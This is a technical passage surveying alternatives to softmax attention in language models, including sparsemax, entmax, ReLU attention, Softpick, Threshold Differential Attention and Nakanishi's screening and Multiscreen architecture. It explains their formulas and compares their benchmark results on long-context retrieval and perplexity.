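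However, a sigmoid never reaches zero, so every key gets some weight. The length of the text also affects the weighting. If the bias is $-\ln n$, the same match gets a lower weight in a longer text. If the bias is fixed, the match keeps its weight, but the total weight on irrelevant keys grows with the text. To hold that total steady, the model would have to lower the irrelevant scores by about 2.1 each time the text became eight times as long.

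Ramapuram and colleagues' speech models show what can go wrong. The models were trained on recordings averaging 10 to 15 seconds, then transcribed talks that included segments longer than 30 seconds. The table gives the percentage of wrong words on these long segments. The adjusted bias depended on each recording's length, while the other started at −10, changed during training and was then the same for every recording.

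| Position encoding | Softmax | Sigmoid, bias adjusted to length | Sigmoid, same bias for every length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 9.5 | 8.6 | 21.8 |
| ALiBi | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| CAPE | 9.1 | 9.7 | 9.3 |

With RoPE, the model with the same fixed bias for every length did about as well as softmax on segments of up to 30 seconds, but made more than twice as many errors on longer ones. ALiBi prevented this, as one would expect, because its penalty keeps distant keys from adding to the total. The fixed bias also worked with CAPE, which adds position information to the token vectors and has no such penalty. A model can therefore sometimes learn scores low enough to cope with the extra keys, but the sigmoid doesn't guarantee that it will.

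## Sparse and rectified weights: which can reject a key, and which can reject them all

A sigmoid gives every key some weight, so thousands of poor matches can still add up. Weights of exactly zero would prevent this, and two families of functions produce them. Sparsemax and entmax compute a threshold from all of a query's scores, give zero weight to every key that scores below it, and keep the total weight at one. Rectified attention uses a fixed threshold instead and lets the total vary. Softpick is a hybrid that uses a fixed threshold but still divides by a sum.

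The table applies these functions to the two sets of scores used earlier. The rectified weights (ReLU) are shown before any scaling.

| Function | Weights for 2, 0, 0 | Weights for −8, −10, −10 | Can reject one key | Can reject all keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | No | No |
| Sparsemax | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | No |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | No |
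| ReLU | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Squared ReLU | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Softpick | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes |

### A threshold that moves with the scores

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, define sparsemax as the set of weights closest to the scores, among all sets that are never negative and sum to one. The solution subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and clips the result at zero:

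$$a_j = \max(s_j - \tau,\ 0), \qquad \tau = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} s_j - 1}{|S|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of keys with nonzero weight. To find it, one sorts the scores from highest to lowest and takes the largest $k$ for which $1 + k\,s_{(k)}$ exceeds the sum of the top $k$ scores, where $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest. For the scores 2, 0 and 0, $S$ contains only the first key, so $\tau$ is 1 and the weights are 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting 10 from every score gives −8, −10 and −10, which changes $\tau$ to −9 but leaves the weights the same. Four keys with equal scores get 0.25 each, whether they match the query well or badly. Martins and Astudillo prove that sparsemax is shift-invariant like softmax, so it also measures only relative relevance.

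No sparsemax weight can exceed one, so the threshold is never more than 1 below the best score. Any key that scores at least 1 less than the best one gets a weight of zero, and adding a million such keys doesn't change the other weights. A smaller lead still gives some protection. If one key leads $N-1$ tied keys by $D < 1$, its weight is $D + (1-D)/N$, so a key with a lead of 0.5 keeps more than half the weight in a text of any length. With softmax, a key with the same lead among a million keys gets less than two millionths of the weight. But sparsemax doesn't help against distractors that score as high as the relevant key, because they get the same weight as it does.

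Entmax is a family of functions that runs from softmax to sparsemax:

$$a_j = \max\big((\alpha - 1)\,s_j - \tau,\ 0\big)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

The threshold again makes the weights sum to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, entmax becomes softmax, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is sparsemax. A key gets no weight if it scores at least $1/(\alpha-1)$ below the best one, a gap of 2 for the common choice of $\alpha = 1.5$. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09; entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$ gives 0.83, 0.17 and 0; and sparsemax gives 1, 0 and 0.

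On short inputs, exact zeros make little difference to accuracy. *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention* (Martins, Niculae and colleagues, 2021) compared sparsemax with softmax on answering questions about images. Sparsemax scored 69.19 per cent against 69.04 for softmax with one way of encoding the image, and 70.40 against 70.56 with another.

### Entmax on longer texts

Entmax might help more in long texts, where softmax weights disperse. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove that, with entmax, a new key need not take any weight from the existing ones. They also show that entmax avoids full dispersion if the number of selected keys grows slowly enough compared with the length of the text. Whether the number grows that slowly depends on the scores.

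Entmax can also select too few keys. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest grows with the square root of $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of keys. More of the keys then fall below the cutoff, even if the head needs many of them. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by a learned factor before applying entmax, and call the result ASEntmax:

$$s'_j = \big(\delta + \beta\,(\ln n)^{\gamma}\big)\, s_j$$

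In each head, the current token determines $\beta$, which is positive, and $\gamma$, which can have either sign. When $\gamma$ is positive, selection becomes stricter as the text gets longer. When $\delta = 0$ and $\gamma = -0.5$, the factor cancels the growth in the range of normally distributed scores.

Vasylenko and colleagues trained small models on three artificial tasks, using sequences of 64 tokens, and tested them on longer ones. In the recall task, a model must find the values that belong to several keys, each a few tokens long. The other two tasks are reversing and sorting a sequence. Half the heads used ALiBi, which penalises distant tokens, and half had no position encoding. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

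| Method | Recall, 4,096 tokens | Recall, 16,384 | Recall, 65,536 | Reversal, 128 | Reversal, 256 | Sorting, 128 | Sorting, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.8 | 80.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Top 32 keys only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 57.0 | 92.5 | 0.0 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 98.3 | 90.6 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Entmax | 92.7 | 66.8 | 9.3 | 86.0 | 28.5 | 99.3 | 57.8 |
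| ASEntmax | 99.6 | 99.0 | 95.3 | 99.8 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 79.7 |

Exact zeros helped with reversal and sorting, where both softmax methods failed completely. But in the recall task, plain entmax did worse than softmax at 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. Keeping only the 32 highest-scoring keys also produces exact zeros, but recall fell to 6.2 per cent at just 256 tokens. The large gains at extreme lengths needed both the zeros and the scaling. In a fourth task, copying, ASEntmax was barely ahead of softmax at 4,096 tokens (86.6 to 85.5 per cent), and Scalable-Softmax did best with 95.8 per cent.

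Vasylenko and colleagues also trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. The table gives the models' perplexity on scientific papers from arXiv and the percentage of facts they retrieved in two search tasks from RULER.

| Method | Perplexity, 2,000 tokens | Perplexity, 16,000 | Easier search, 8,000 | Easier search, 16,000 | Harder search, 4,000 | Harder search, 8,000 |
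|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 17.10 | 12.71 | 11.4 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 17.02 | 12.31 | 92.0 | 75.2 | 64.4 | 14.8 |
| Entmax | 16.85 | 10.07 | 21.6 | 1.2 | 64.8 | 7.2 |
| ASEntmax | 16.86 | 10.01 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 83.2 | 25.4 |

Entmax alone accounts for nearly all the improvement in perplexity, but it hardly helps the easier search at 16,000 tokens. The position encoding may explain the difference. Vasylenko and colleagues point out that entmax turns ALiBi's penalty into a hard cutoff, beyond which tokens get no weight. At 16,000 tokens, the ALiBi heads may therefore attend to a window much like those in training. That would keep the predictions stable, but the heads would be rejecting distant tokens because of their position, not their content.

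### A threshold fixed at zero

Rectified attention uses the positive part of each score as the weight. The rectifier is also called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, so most papers call this ReLU attention:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},\ 0)^p}{L}$$

Here $L$ is the sequence length, and $p$ is 1 for ReLU attention and 2 for squared ReLU attention. Apart from the division by $L$, a key's weight depends only on its own score. If every score is negative, the head outputs exactly zero, so it needs no sink, as the theorem in the section on sinks confirms.

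The weights have no upper limit. A score of 20 gives a weight of 20 before dividing by $L$, or 400 with squaring, so one extreme score can dominate the output. The total also grows with the number of positive scores. If 4,096 scores follow a standard normal distribution, as they roughly do at the start of training, their positive parts add up to about 1,600. Dividing by $L$ reduces this to 0.4, which is close to softmax's total of one.

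In *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023), Wortsman, Lee and colleagues tested seven functions, including ReLU, squared ReLU and sigmoid, in image models of several sizes, dividing by $L$ raised to various powers between 0 and 1. Accuracy was usually best with a power near 1, where no function was clearly ahead. ReLU attention divided by $L$ approached or matched softmax attention for the same training compute. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that the division keeps the average weight near its usual size at the start of training, but they are unsure why it helps.

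Each of these image models splits every image into the same number of patches, so $L$ is constant and the tests do not show how ReLU attention performs when length varies. In a text eight times as long, dividing by $L$ cuts a relevant key's weight to an eighth. Keys with negative scores still get zero weight, whereas softmax would give them some of the weight the relevant key lost, but the head's whole output shrinks.

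Rescaling the head's output to a standard size can replace the division. ReLA, an earlier design, does this. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested it in language models with 162 million parameters in *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling*. ReLA gave 94 per cent of keys a weight of exactly zero, but it had a higher validation loss than softmax (3.166 compared with 3.120). They suggest that a fixed threshold lets in too much noise, because a longer text contains more unrelated keys that score above zero by chance.

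Because this design rescales each head's output, as other designs do, a single weak match produces an output about as long as an excellent match would. A head that selects no key still outputs zero, so the output's length shows whether any key was selected, but not how well it matched.

### Softpick

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, tried to combine the zeros of a rectifier with the stable training of softmax. They subtract one from each exponential, which makes it negative whenever the score is negative, and clip it at zero in the numerator only:

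$$a_j = \frac{\max(e^{s_j} - 1,\ 0)}{\sum_l \lvert e^{s_l} - 1 \rvert + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Keys with negative scores get no weight, but they still add to the denominator, so the total weight can lie anywhere between zero and one. Zuhri and colleagues also tried a simpler variant that applies softmax only to keys with non-negative scores. After 10,000 training steps, 26 per cent of its heads still had a sink, compared with 35 per cent for softmax and none for Softpick. Setting some weights to zero did not remove all the sinks when the remaining weights still had to sum to one.

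However, the keys that Softpick rejects still dilute the weights of the others. A key with a very low score adds almost 1 to Softpick's denominator but almost nothing to softmax's. If one key scores 2 and a thousand others score −3, the best key gets a weight of 0.13 from softmax but only 0.007 from Softpick. Among 4,096 keys, a single match needs a score of about 8.3 to get a weight of 0.5 from Softpick if all the others score very low. It needs the same score to get that weight from a sigmoid with a bias of $-\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of keys.

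Zuhri and colleagues trained models with 340 million parameters on 52 billion tokens and models with 1.8 billion parameters on 104 billion tokens. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The few zeros in the softmax models come from rounding.

| Measure | Softmax, 340M | Softpick, 340M | Softmax, 1.8B | Softpick, 1.8B |
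|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with a sink | 63.4% | 0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Weights of exactly zero | 4.5% | 99.3% | 4.3% | 95.6% |
| ARC-Easy accuracy | 60.4 | 61.1 | 72.7 | 68.6 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 36.3 | 36.2 | 49.4 | 43.5 |
| WikiText perplexity | 23.9 | 24.3 | 15.1 | 17.9 |

Softpick matched softmax in the smaller model but fell clearly behind in the larger one, which had 1.8 billion parameters. The gap in training loss was 0.004 in the smaller model and 0.12 in the larger one. Softpick's advantage when model weights are stored at low precision also disappeared in the larger model. With weights stored as 3-bit numbers by one common method, the smaller Softpick model scored 29.1 per cent on LAMBADA and the smaller softmax model scored 23.7 per cent. In the larger models, Softpick scored 36.8 per cent and softmax 40.7 per cent.

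Softpick did not help models ignore irrelevant text either. In a test that hid a number in about 4,200 tokens of filler, the smaller Softpick model found it 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent for softmax. Zuhri and colleagues suspect that rejected keys dilute the relevant ones too much in long texts, a problem they call underscoring. Scaling the scores, as Scalable-Softmax does, made the model worse overall and lowered its LAMBADA accuracy from 36.2 to 33.2 per cent. Their other explanation is that many heads stop working.

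### Dead heads

If every score for a query is clearly negative, a small change to the head's matrices leaves them all negative, so the weights stay at zero. The scores get no gradient from that query, and neither do the values, because no value reaches the output. Sood, Singh and Bansal (2026), in *Underscoring the Problem*, prove this for Softpick's weights and scores, and the same argument applies to ReLU attention. A head is called dead if this happens for nearly every query.

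Sparsemax has a milder form of the problem. Martins and Astudillo show that a rejected key's score gets no gradient, and their formula also implies that when one key has all the weight, no score gets a gradient. But at least one key always contributes its value, so the head still learns something from every query.

A dead head can recover. All queries share the same matrices, so a head learns whenever any query has a positive score. Changes in earlier layers can also turn negative scores positive. Zuhri and colleagues counted a head as dead if its output was practically zero for at least 95 per cent of tokens. The share of dead heads peaked at the first check, after 10,000 steps, and then fell steadily until the end of training, from 17 to 9 per cent in the smaller Softpick model and from 43 to 21 per cent in the larger one. Zuhri and colleagues therefore suggest that longer training might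 help.

This definition also covers heads that work as intended, such as one that connects pronouns to nouns. To see whether the dead heads mattered, Zuhri and colleagues switched them off completely. In the smaller model, perplexity rose from 26.5 to 65.4, so some of these heads must have been important on the few tokens where they were active. In the larger model, it rose only from 20.9 to 21.5. Most of that model's dead heads seem to have been wasted capacity, which fits the weaker results at that size.

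### Why removing the dilution breaks training

One remedy for underscoring is to leave the rejected keys out of Softpick's denominator. Sood and colleagues tested this by splitting the denominator into a part $D^+$ from positive scores and a part $D^-$ from negative ones. Suppose a query has two keys that score 0.00001 and −1. With the full denominator, the first key gets a weight of about 0.00002. With $D^+$ alone and $\epsilon$ at one millionth, it gets 0.91, although the match is barely better than one the head would reject. A tiny change in the score can therefore move the output from almost nothing to almost a full value, which makes the gradient very large.

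Some queries have no positive score even at the start of training, when scores are as likely to be negative as positive. The first token has only one key, which scores below zero half the time, and the second token's two keys both score below zero a quarter of the time. If the scores are independent, each head should average about one such query per text, usually near the beginning. Sood and colleagues found such queries in all 12 layers of a newly initialized model with 130 million parameters, as well as others that were close to having no positive score.

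This model learned nothing when it was trained with only $D^+$ in the denominator and with gradients calculated as if $D^-$ were still there. Its loss stayed at the level of random guessing, and its gradients reached lengths of $10^{12}$ and more. Keeping 11 or 30 per cent of $D^-$ also failed within 1,000 steps. Softpick itself trained normally, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why Softpick Fails at Initialization*. $D^-$ therefore keeps training stable, even though it dilutes relevant keys.

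A trained model tolerates the change better. Starting from the public 340-million-parameter Softpick model, Sood and colleagues reduced the share of $D^-$ step by step. At 11 per cent, the model still found a number hidden in about 1,000 tokens of filler 97 per cent of the time, the same as before. But at about 3,200 tokens its success rate fell from 87 to 63 per cent, and with no $D^-$ the rate fell to zero at every length. Reducing dilution therefore did not improve retrieval in this experiment, although the model had only 1,000 steps to adapt and each figure comes from 30 trials.

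Only one of Sood and colleagues' variants trained stably from scratch. It uses the full denominator for the weights but ignores $D^-$ when computing gradients. At 230 million parameters, 23 of its 238 heads were dead, compared with 29 for Softpick. The variant found the hidden number every time in texts of about 1,000 tokens, while Softpick never did. They note that this would be consistent with underscoring in larger models, but that they can't rule out chance with one run per setting. Chance seems more likely, since Softpick succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time at 130 million parameters and 97 per cent in the public model with 340 million.

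### A threshold that rises with the text

Huang and colleagues' own design, Threshold Differential Attention, counters noise in rectified attention with a threshold that rises along the text. It first scales every query and key to a length of one, so that the score is the cosine of the angle between them and always lies between −1 and 1. For the token at position $i$, the weights are

$$a_{ij} = \max(s_{ij} - \tau_i,\ 0)^2, \qquad \tau_i = \beta \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln\big((i+1)/\kappa\big)}{d}}$$

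where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ and $\kappa$ to 1. For keys with 64 entries, the threshold is 0.38 at position 100, 0.51 at position 4,096 and 0.60 at position 100,000.

The formula accounts for how high unrelated keys score by chance. Two random vectors with many entries are usually close to perpendicular, but the best accidental match scores higher as the number of keys grows. Huang and colleagues prove that if unrelated scores average zero and high ones are no more common than in a suitable bell curve, each unrelated key has at most a $\kappa/(i+1)$ probability of passing the threshold. The expected number that pass is therefore at most $\kappa$, however long the text.

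Real scores fit this assumption only roughly. In the layers Huang and colleagues checked, scores more than four standard deviations from zero were between 5 and 290 times as common as in a normal distribution. Some of these will have been genuine matches. The theorem also doesn't cover distractors that score high because they resemble the relevant text.

Each head then computes a second set of weights from separate queries and keys and subtracts a multiple of it from the first. This is meant to cancel matches that carry no useful information. In one head, the word *the* got negative weights from many queries. Huang and colleagues prove that if chance matches in the two sets are independent, the expected number of unrelated keys that pass both thresholds falls towards zero as the text grows. This does not show that subtraction removes noise, because an unrelated key that passes only one threshold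 remains in the output, with a positive or negative weight, and two sets of weights can let in twice as many of these keys as one set. If subtraction helps, it must be because the two sets share matches that are not due to chance.

The results for the 162-million-parameter models separate the two changes:

| Design | Validation loss | Weights of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.120 | 0% |
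| Entmax | 3.194 | 43% |
| ReLA | 3.166 | 94% |
| ReLA with a second set of weights | 3.129 | 96% |
| Rising threshold, one set of weights | 3.132 | 92% |
| Threshold Differential Attention | 3.119 | 99% |

The rising threshold and the subtraction each closed most of the gap between ReLA and softmax, but together they only matched softmax. Squaring mattered even more, since removing it raised the full design's loss to 3.207.

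After 500 more training steps to adapt the models to longer contexts, the full design found a hidden number in 4,000 tokens of filler in 15 of 100 trials, compared with 6 for softmax. When the text contained two hidden items, the full design scored 82 per cent and softmax scored zero. Finding two items should be harder than finding one, so the format of the test probably affected the results. The full design also beat softmax on all four long-document tasks, which included summarising meetings, but entmax did best on three of them despite its higher loss.

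Threshold Differential Attention can also produce dead heads, as Huang and colleagues warn. In some layers of their trained model, one of the two sets of weights was almost entirely zero. The design rescales each head's output to a standard size, so, like ReLA, it loses most of the information about how strong a match was.

The rising threshold also changes what counts as relevant. A key with a cosine of 0.55 passes at position 4,096 but fails at position 100,000. A fixed threshold would give the same result at both positions, but more unrelated keys would pass it by chance as the text grew.

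## Screening: a fixed threshold on bounded similarity

Screening, like Threshold Differential Attention, compares cosines with a threshold. In Threshold Differential Attention the threshold rises along the text, but in screening each head learns one threshold during training and uses it at every position and text length. A key whose cosine is below the threshold gets a weight of exactly zero, and this can happen to every key at once. Nakanishi designed screening to meet the definition of absolute relevance and calls the weight a relevance value.

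### From a query and a key to a relevance value

A screening head computes queries, keys and values as usual, then scales each vector to length one. The dot product of a query and a key, called their similarity, is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A long query can no longer raise its scores with all the keys, which was one reason raw attention scores could not measure relevance.

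A rule called Trim turns the similarity $s_{ij}$ into a relevance value:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \left(\frac{\max\big(s_{ij} - (1 - r),\ 0\big)}{r}\right)^2$$

The acceptance width $r$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. A key is irrelevant if its similarity is $1 - r$ or less, and above this threshold its relevance rises to 1 for a perfect match. With $r = 0.5$, the rule gives these values:

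| Similarity | Relevance |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 or less | 0 |

Trim is a squared ReLU with a movable threshold, rescaled so that no weight exceeds one. The squaring makes relevance rise slowly just above the threshold, so a key that barely passes has almost no effect.

The threshold also gives the similarities a fixed reference point. Adding the same vector to every key doesn't change the predictions of a softmax model, but it would change those of a screening model by moving some keys above the threshold and others below it.

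All of a head's queries share the same threshold. A head that connects pronouns to nouns can still output nothing for a comma, but only if the comma's query points away from every key in reach, including the comma's own.

### The distance window

The head multiplies each relevance value by a factor that falls with distance. If $x = (i-j)/w$ is the distance between the two tokens as a fraction of a learned window $w$, the factor is

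$$m_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 - 2x^2 & \text{if } 0 \le x < \tfrac12 \\ 2(1-x)^2 & \text{if } \tfrac12 \le x < 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a window of 100 tokens, a key 10 tokens back keeps 98 per cent of its relevance, one 50 tokens back keeps half, and one 100 or more tokens back keeps none. A head can therefore reject a key because of its content or its position, and only rejection based on content counts towards absolute relevance.

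Some heads learn windows longer than any text in training. After training, Nakanishi sets these windows to infinity, which makes the factor 1 at every distance. This change is made once, regardless of the length of the test text, so it does not count as inference scaling under the definition. It is still an adjustment for long texts, and the results below depend on it to some extent.

Screening also has its own position encoding, MiPE (minimal positional encoding). The usual rotation, RoPE, turns every pair of entries in the queries and keys. MiPE turns only the first two entries, by an angle per token that depends on the window:

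$$\theta(w) = \frac{\pi}{w}\left(1 - \frac{w}{w_{\text{th}}}\right) \ \text{ if } w < w_{\text{th}}, \qquad \theta(w) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

An earlier version of the paper sets $w_{\text{th}}$ to 256. A head with a window of 64 then rotates by about 2 degrees per token, or 135 degrees over the whole window. A head with a window of 256 or more does not rotate. If its window is infinite, a matching key gets the same relevance 100,000 tokens back as 300 tokens back. With RoPE, by contrast, a model reading long texts has to handle rotations it never encountered in training.

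### Adding up the values

The head multiplies each value by its relevance and the distance factor, adds up the results and limits the length of the sum:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, m_{ij}\, \bar v_j, \qquad u_i = \frac{\tanh \lVert h_i \rVert}{\lVert h_i \rVert}\, h_i$$

Here $\bar v_j$ is the value scaled to unit length. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its input for small inputs and levels off at one for large ones. Nakanishi calls this last step TanhNorm.

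Suppose a head with $r = 0.5$ and an infinite window compares a query with three keys whose similarities to it are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their relevance values are 0.64, 0.04 and 0, and adding a fourth key would not change them. If all three similarities were 0.5 lower, the head would output exactly zero without a sink.

The length of the output also reflects how good a match is. A single perfect match gives an output of length 0.76, and a single key with relevance 0.04 gives an output of length 0.04. Several designs discussed earlier lose this information because they rescale the output to a standard size.

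However, limiting the length brings back some competition, because a key's contribution to the output then depends on the other keys, even though its relevance does not. Suppose that one key matches perfectly and that other keys pass the threshold by accident, with values that add up to a vector of length 3 at right angles to the matching key's value. The matching key's relevance is still 1, but its part of the output shrinks from 0.76 to 0.32.

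As with other rectified weights, no gradient passes through the similarity of a rejected key, so a screening head could in principle end up rejecting every key and stop learning. But screening avoids the instability that Sood and colleagues found when they removed the rejected keys from Softpick's denominator, because it never divides by a sum of weights. If only one key passes the threshold, and only barely, the output is tiny rather than nearly that key's full value vector.

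### How many irrelevant keys pass by chance

A longer text contains more accidental matches. This problem led Huang and colleagues to use a threshold that rises with text length, and it also affects a fixed threshold. We can estimate the effect by assuming that unrelated queries and keys point in random directions. The table gives this estimate for a head with an infinite window and keys with 16 entries, the size in an earlier version of the paper.

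| Acceptance width | Threshold | Unrelated keys that pass | Their total relevance among 4,096 keys | Among 131,072 keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | Close to 0 | 50% | 128 | 4,096 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2% | 3 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.006% | 0.007 | 0.2 |

A perfect match has a relevance of 1, so only the strictest of these heads could pick it out of 131,072 unrelated keys. The problem should be milder in practice because unrelated values partly cancel, training can move irrelevant keys away from a head's queries, and accidental matches are rarer with longer keys. With 64-entry keys, only about one unrelated key in 90,000 would pass a threshold of 0.5.

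The learned thresholds are often low. In a 4-billion-parameter model, Nakanishi found that acceptance widths varied a lot but were often close to one, so many heads accept almost any key with a positive similarity. Most heads also had short or medium windows, which probably reject many more tokens than the threshold does.

### Multiscreen

Nakanishi built a language model, Multiscreen, around screening. Each layer has a set of parallel units called tiles, which combine some functions of the attention and feedforward parts they replace. A tile contains one screening head and a gate computed from the current token. The tile multiplies the head's output by the gate, entry by entry, then passes the result through an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream. The model with 286 million parameters has 32 layers of 32 tiles each.

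Multiscreen also scales its token embeddings and the final vector it uses to predict the next token to a length of one. It learns an overall scale for the embeddings and for the predictions.

### Twelve mechanisms in the same transformer

Multiscreen differs from a transformer in too many ways to show what screening itself contributes. Nakanishi therefore compared 12 attention mechanisms in the same 353-million-parameter transformer, keeping everything else the same, including the training texts of 4,096 tokens. Three are versions of screening. The other nine are ordinary softmax, softmax with ALiBi, softmax over a sliding window, Miller's formula, Scalable-Softmax, entmax, sigmoid, squared ReLU, and Forgetting Attention, which reduces the weight of earlier tokens at a rate that depends on the text.

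The table compares the main designs on five of the properties in the definition of absolute relevance.

| Mechanism | Total can vary | Keys weighed independently | Weights bounded | Can reject one key | Can reject all keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Miller's formula | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Scalable-Softmax | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Entmax | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
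| Sigmoid | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Squared ReLU | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Screening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ALiBi, Forgetting Attention and the sliding window keep the softmax denominator, so they have the same entries as softmax. Squared ReLU comes closest to screening, but its weights have no upper limit and its formula contains the length of the text.

Two tests then evaluated each model on texts of up to 131,072 tokens, 32 times the training length. One measured perplexity at different positions in PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919.

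The other test, ABCDigits, measures retrieval. The prompt is a shuffled list of lines such as "A=967892", each pairing a capital letter with a six-digit number. The prompt ends with a letter and an equals sign, and the model has to produce that letter's number. The line with the answer occurs only once. Lines for the other 25 letters fill the rest of the list, and each letter always has the same number. About half of these filler lines repeat one letter's line, a quarter repeat another's, and so on, so the answer is not the only rare line.

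Nakanishi tested six text lengths and put the answer at five depths in the list, with 1,000 prompts for each of the 30 combinations. A model had to get all six digits right. Longer prompts contain more lines but no new letters. The test doesn't require knowledge of language or the ability to follow instructions.

| Mechanism | Perplexity beyond 4,096 tokens | Retrieval beyond 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
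| Softmax, Miller's formula, Scalable-Softmax, entmax, sigmoid, squared ReLU | Rises abruptly unless RoPE is adjusted | Falls quickly, even with RoPE adjusted |
| ALiBi, Forgetting Attention, sliding window | Fairly stable | Falls as the text gets longer |
| Screening with RoPE and no window | No abrupt rise | Better than most of the nine rivals, with RoPE adjusted |
| Screening with RoPE and a window | Lower than without a window | Much better than without a window |
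| Screening with MiPE and a window | Low at every length | 100% in all 30 combinations |

ALiBi and Forgetting Attention keep perplexity stable by giving distant tokens little weight, and a sliding window excludes those tokens entirely. As a result, these models miss answers that appear far back in the context, a failure that could not have been detected from perplexity alone.

Only the full version of screening combined low perplexity with reliable retrieval, and it needed no adjustment to the position encoding. Sigmoid and squared ReLU also weigh each key independently, but both failed to retrieve the answers in contexts slightly longer than the training length.

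### Results for the full architecture

For the main comparison, Nakanishi trained Multiscreen and ordinary transformers on 275 billion tokens each. Curves fitted to models of several sizes indicate that Multiscreen needs about 30 per cent fewer parameters to reach a similar validation loss.

The largest models compared have 1.3 billion parameters. On nine tests of general ability, Multiscreen averaged 53.67 per cent accuracy and the transformer 52.41 per cent. Multiscreen did better on eight of the nine, by 1.9 points on average. On the ninth, a set of science exam questions called SciQ, it scored 79.40 per cent against the transformer's 83.40, which reduced its overall lead to 1.26 points.

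The difference in retrieval was larger. On ABCDigits prompts of 4,096 tokens, the 286-million-parameter Multiscreen model found 98.3 per cent of the answers and the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer found 95.2 per cent, although the transformer had the lower validation loss. The gap grew with longer prompts, even when the transformer's position encoding was adjusted to each length. In a simpler test, which involved finding a number hidden in repetitive English text, Multiscreen models with 286 million and 1.3 billion parameters made no errors at any length.

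At 1.3 billion parameters, the transformer took 2.5 to 2.9 times as long as Multiscreen to process a prompt and produce its first token. Much of this difference probably comes from Multiscreen's windows, since the software skips token pairs outside them.

Multiscreen also trains more stably, but this advantage comes from normalisation and has little to do with relevance. Multiscreen was stable even with a learning rate of 1, thousands of times higher than is usual for a transformer of this kind. A transformer without screening was also stable at that rate once Nakanishi normalised its queries, its keys and the final vector.

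The main runs used a much higher learning rate for Multiscreen than for the other architecture. So the saving in parameters reflects screening, the gated tiles and the training settings together, and we can't say how much each contributes.

### How much the threshold contributes

The three versions of screening in the 12-way comparison show that the threshold alone does not produce the result. Adding the window made screening much better at retrieval, and replacing RoPE with MiPE was enough to reach 100 per cent.

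None of the other nine mechanisms had a learned window with MiPE. Six of them used RoPE, which works poorly on texts longer than those in training, even with the standard adjustment. A fairer test of the threshold would give softmax and squared ReLU the same windows and position encoding as screening. If they still failed, the threshold would be the likely reason for screening's success.

Earlier evidence suggests softmax might do much better in such a test. On Vasylenko and colleagues' recall task, softmax models without RoPE were still 97.8 per cent accurate at 64 times the training length. Those models were trained on the task itself, so the figure is not directly comparable with results on ABCDigits, but it shows that softmax can retrieve information far beyond its training length when the position encoding allows it.

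But position encoding cannot explain everything. Screening without a window also used RoPE, and even with no adjustment it avoided the abrupt rise in perplexity that affected the other six RoPE models, so something in the screening head itself must be responsible. It could be the threshold, but the head also differs from the others in its unit-length values and its limit on output length.

An earlier version of the paper has more direct evidence on the threshold. Nakanishi changed one part at a time in Multiscreen models with 28 million parameters and trained each model from three random starts on 69 billion tokens. Fixing the acceptance width at 1 mostly removes the threshold, because the head then accepts every key with a positive similarity.

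| Change | Validation loss | Perplexity in long texts | Retrieval on ABCDigits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.097 | Stable | Best overall |
| Acceptance width fixed at 1 | 3.112 | Rises sharply | Lower |
| No limit on output length | 3.109 | Slightly worse | Much lower, especially in long texts |
| No gate | 3.156 | Slightly worse | Almost unchanged |
| No position encoding | 3.111 | Slightly worse | Somewhat lower |
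| RoPE in place of MiPE | 3.123 | Worse | Very low |

The losses from different starts varied by only about 0.003, so these differences are unlikely to be chance. The acceptance width has a small effect on validation loss, but perplexity in long texts depends on it more than on any other component in the table. We would expect this if weak accidental matches add up as the text grows, and it is the best evidence that learning to reject keys matters. But it supports thresholds above zero in general, including Huang and colleagues' rising threshold, rather than screening as a whole.

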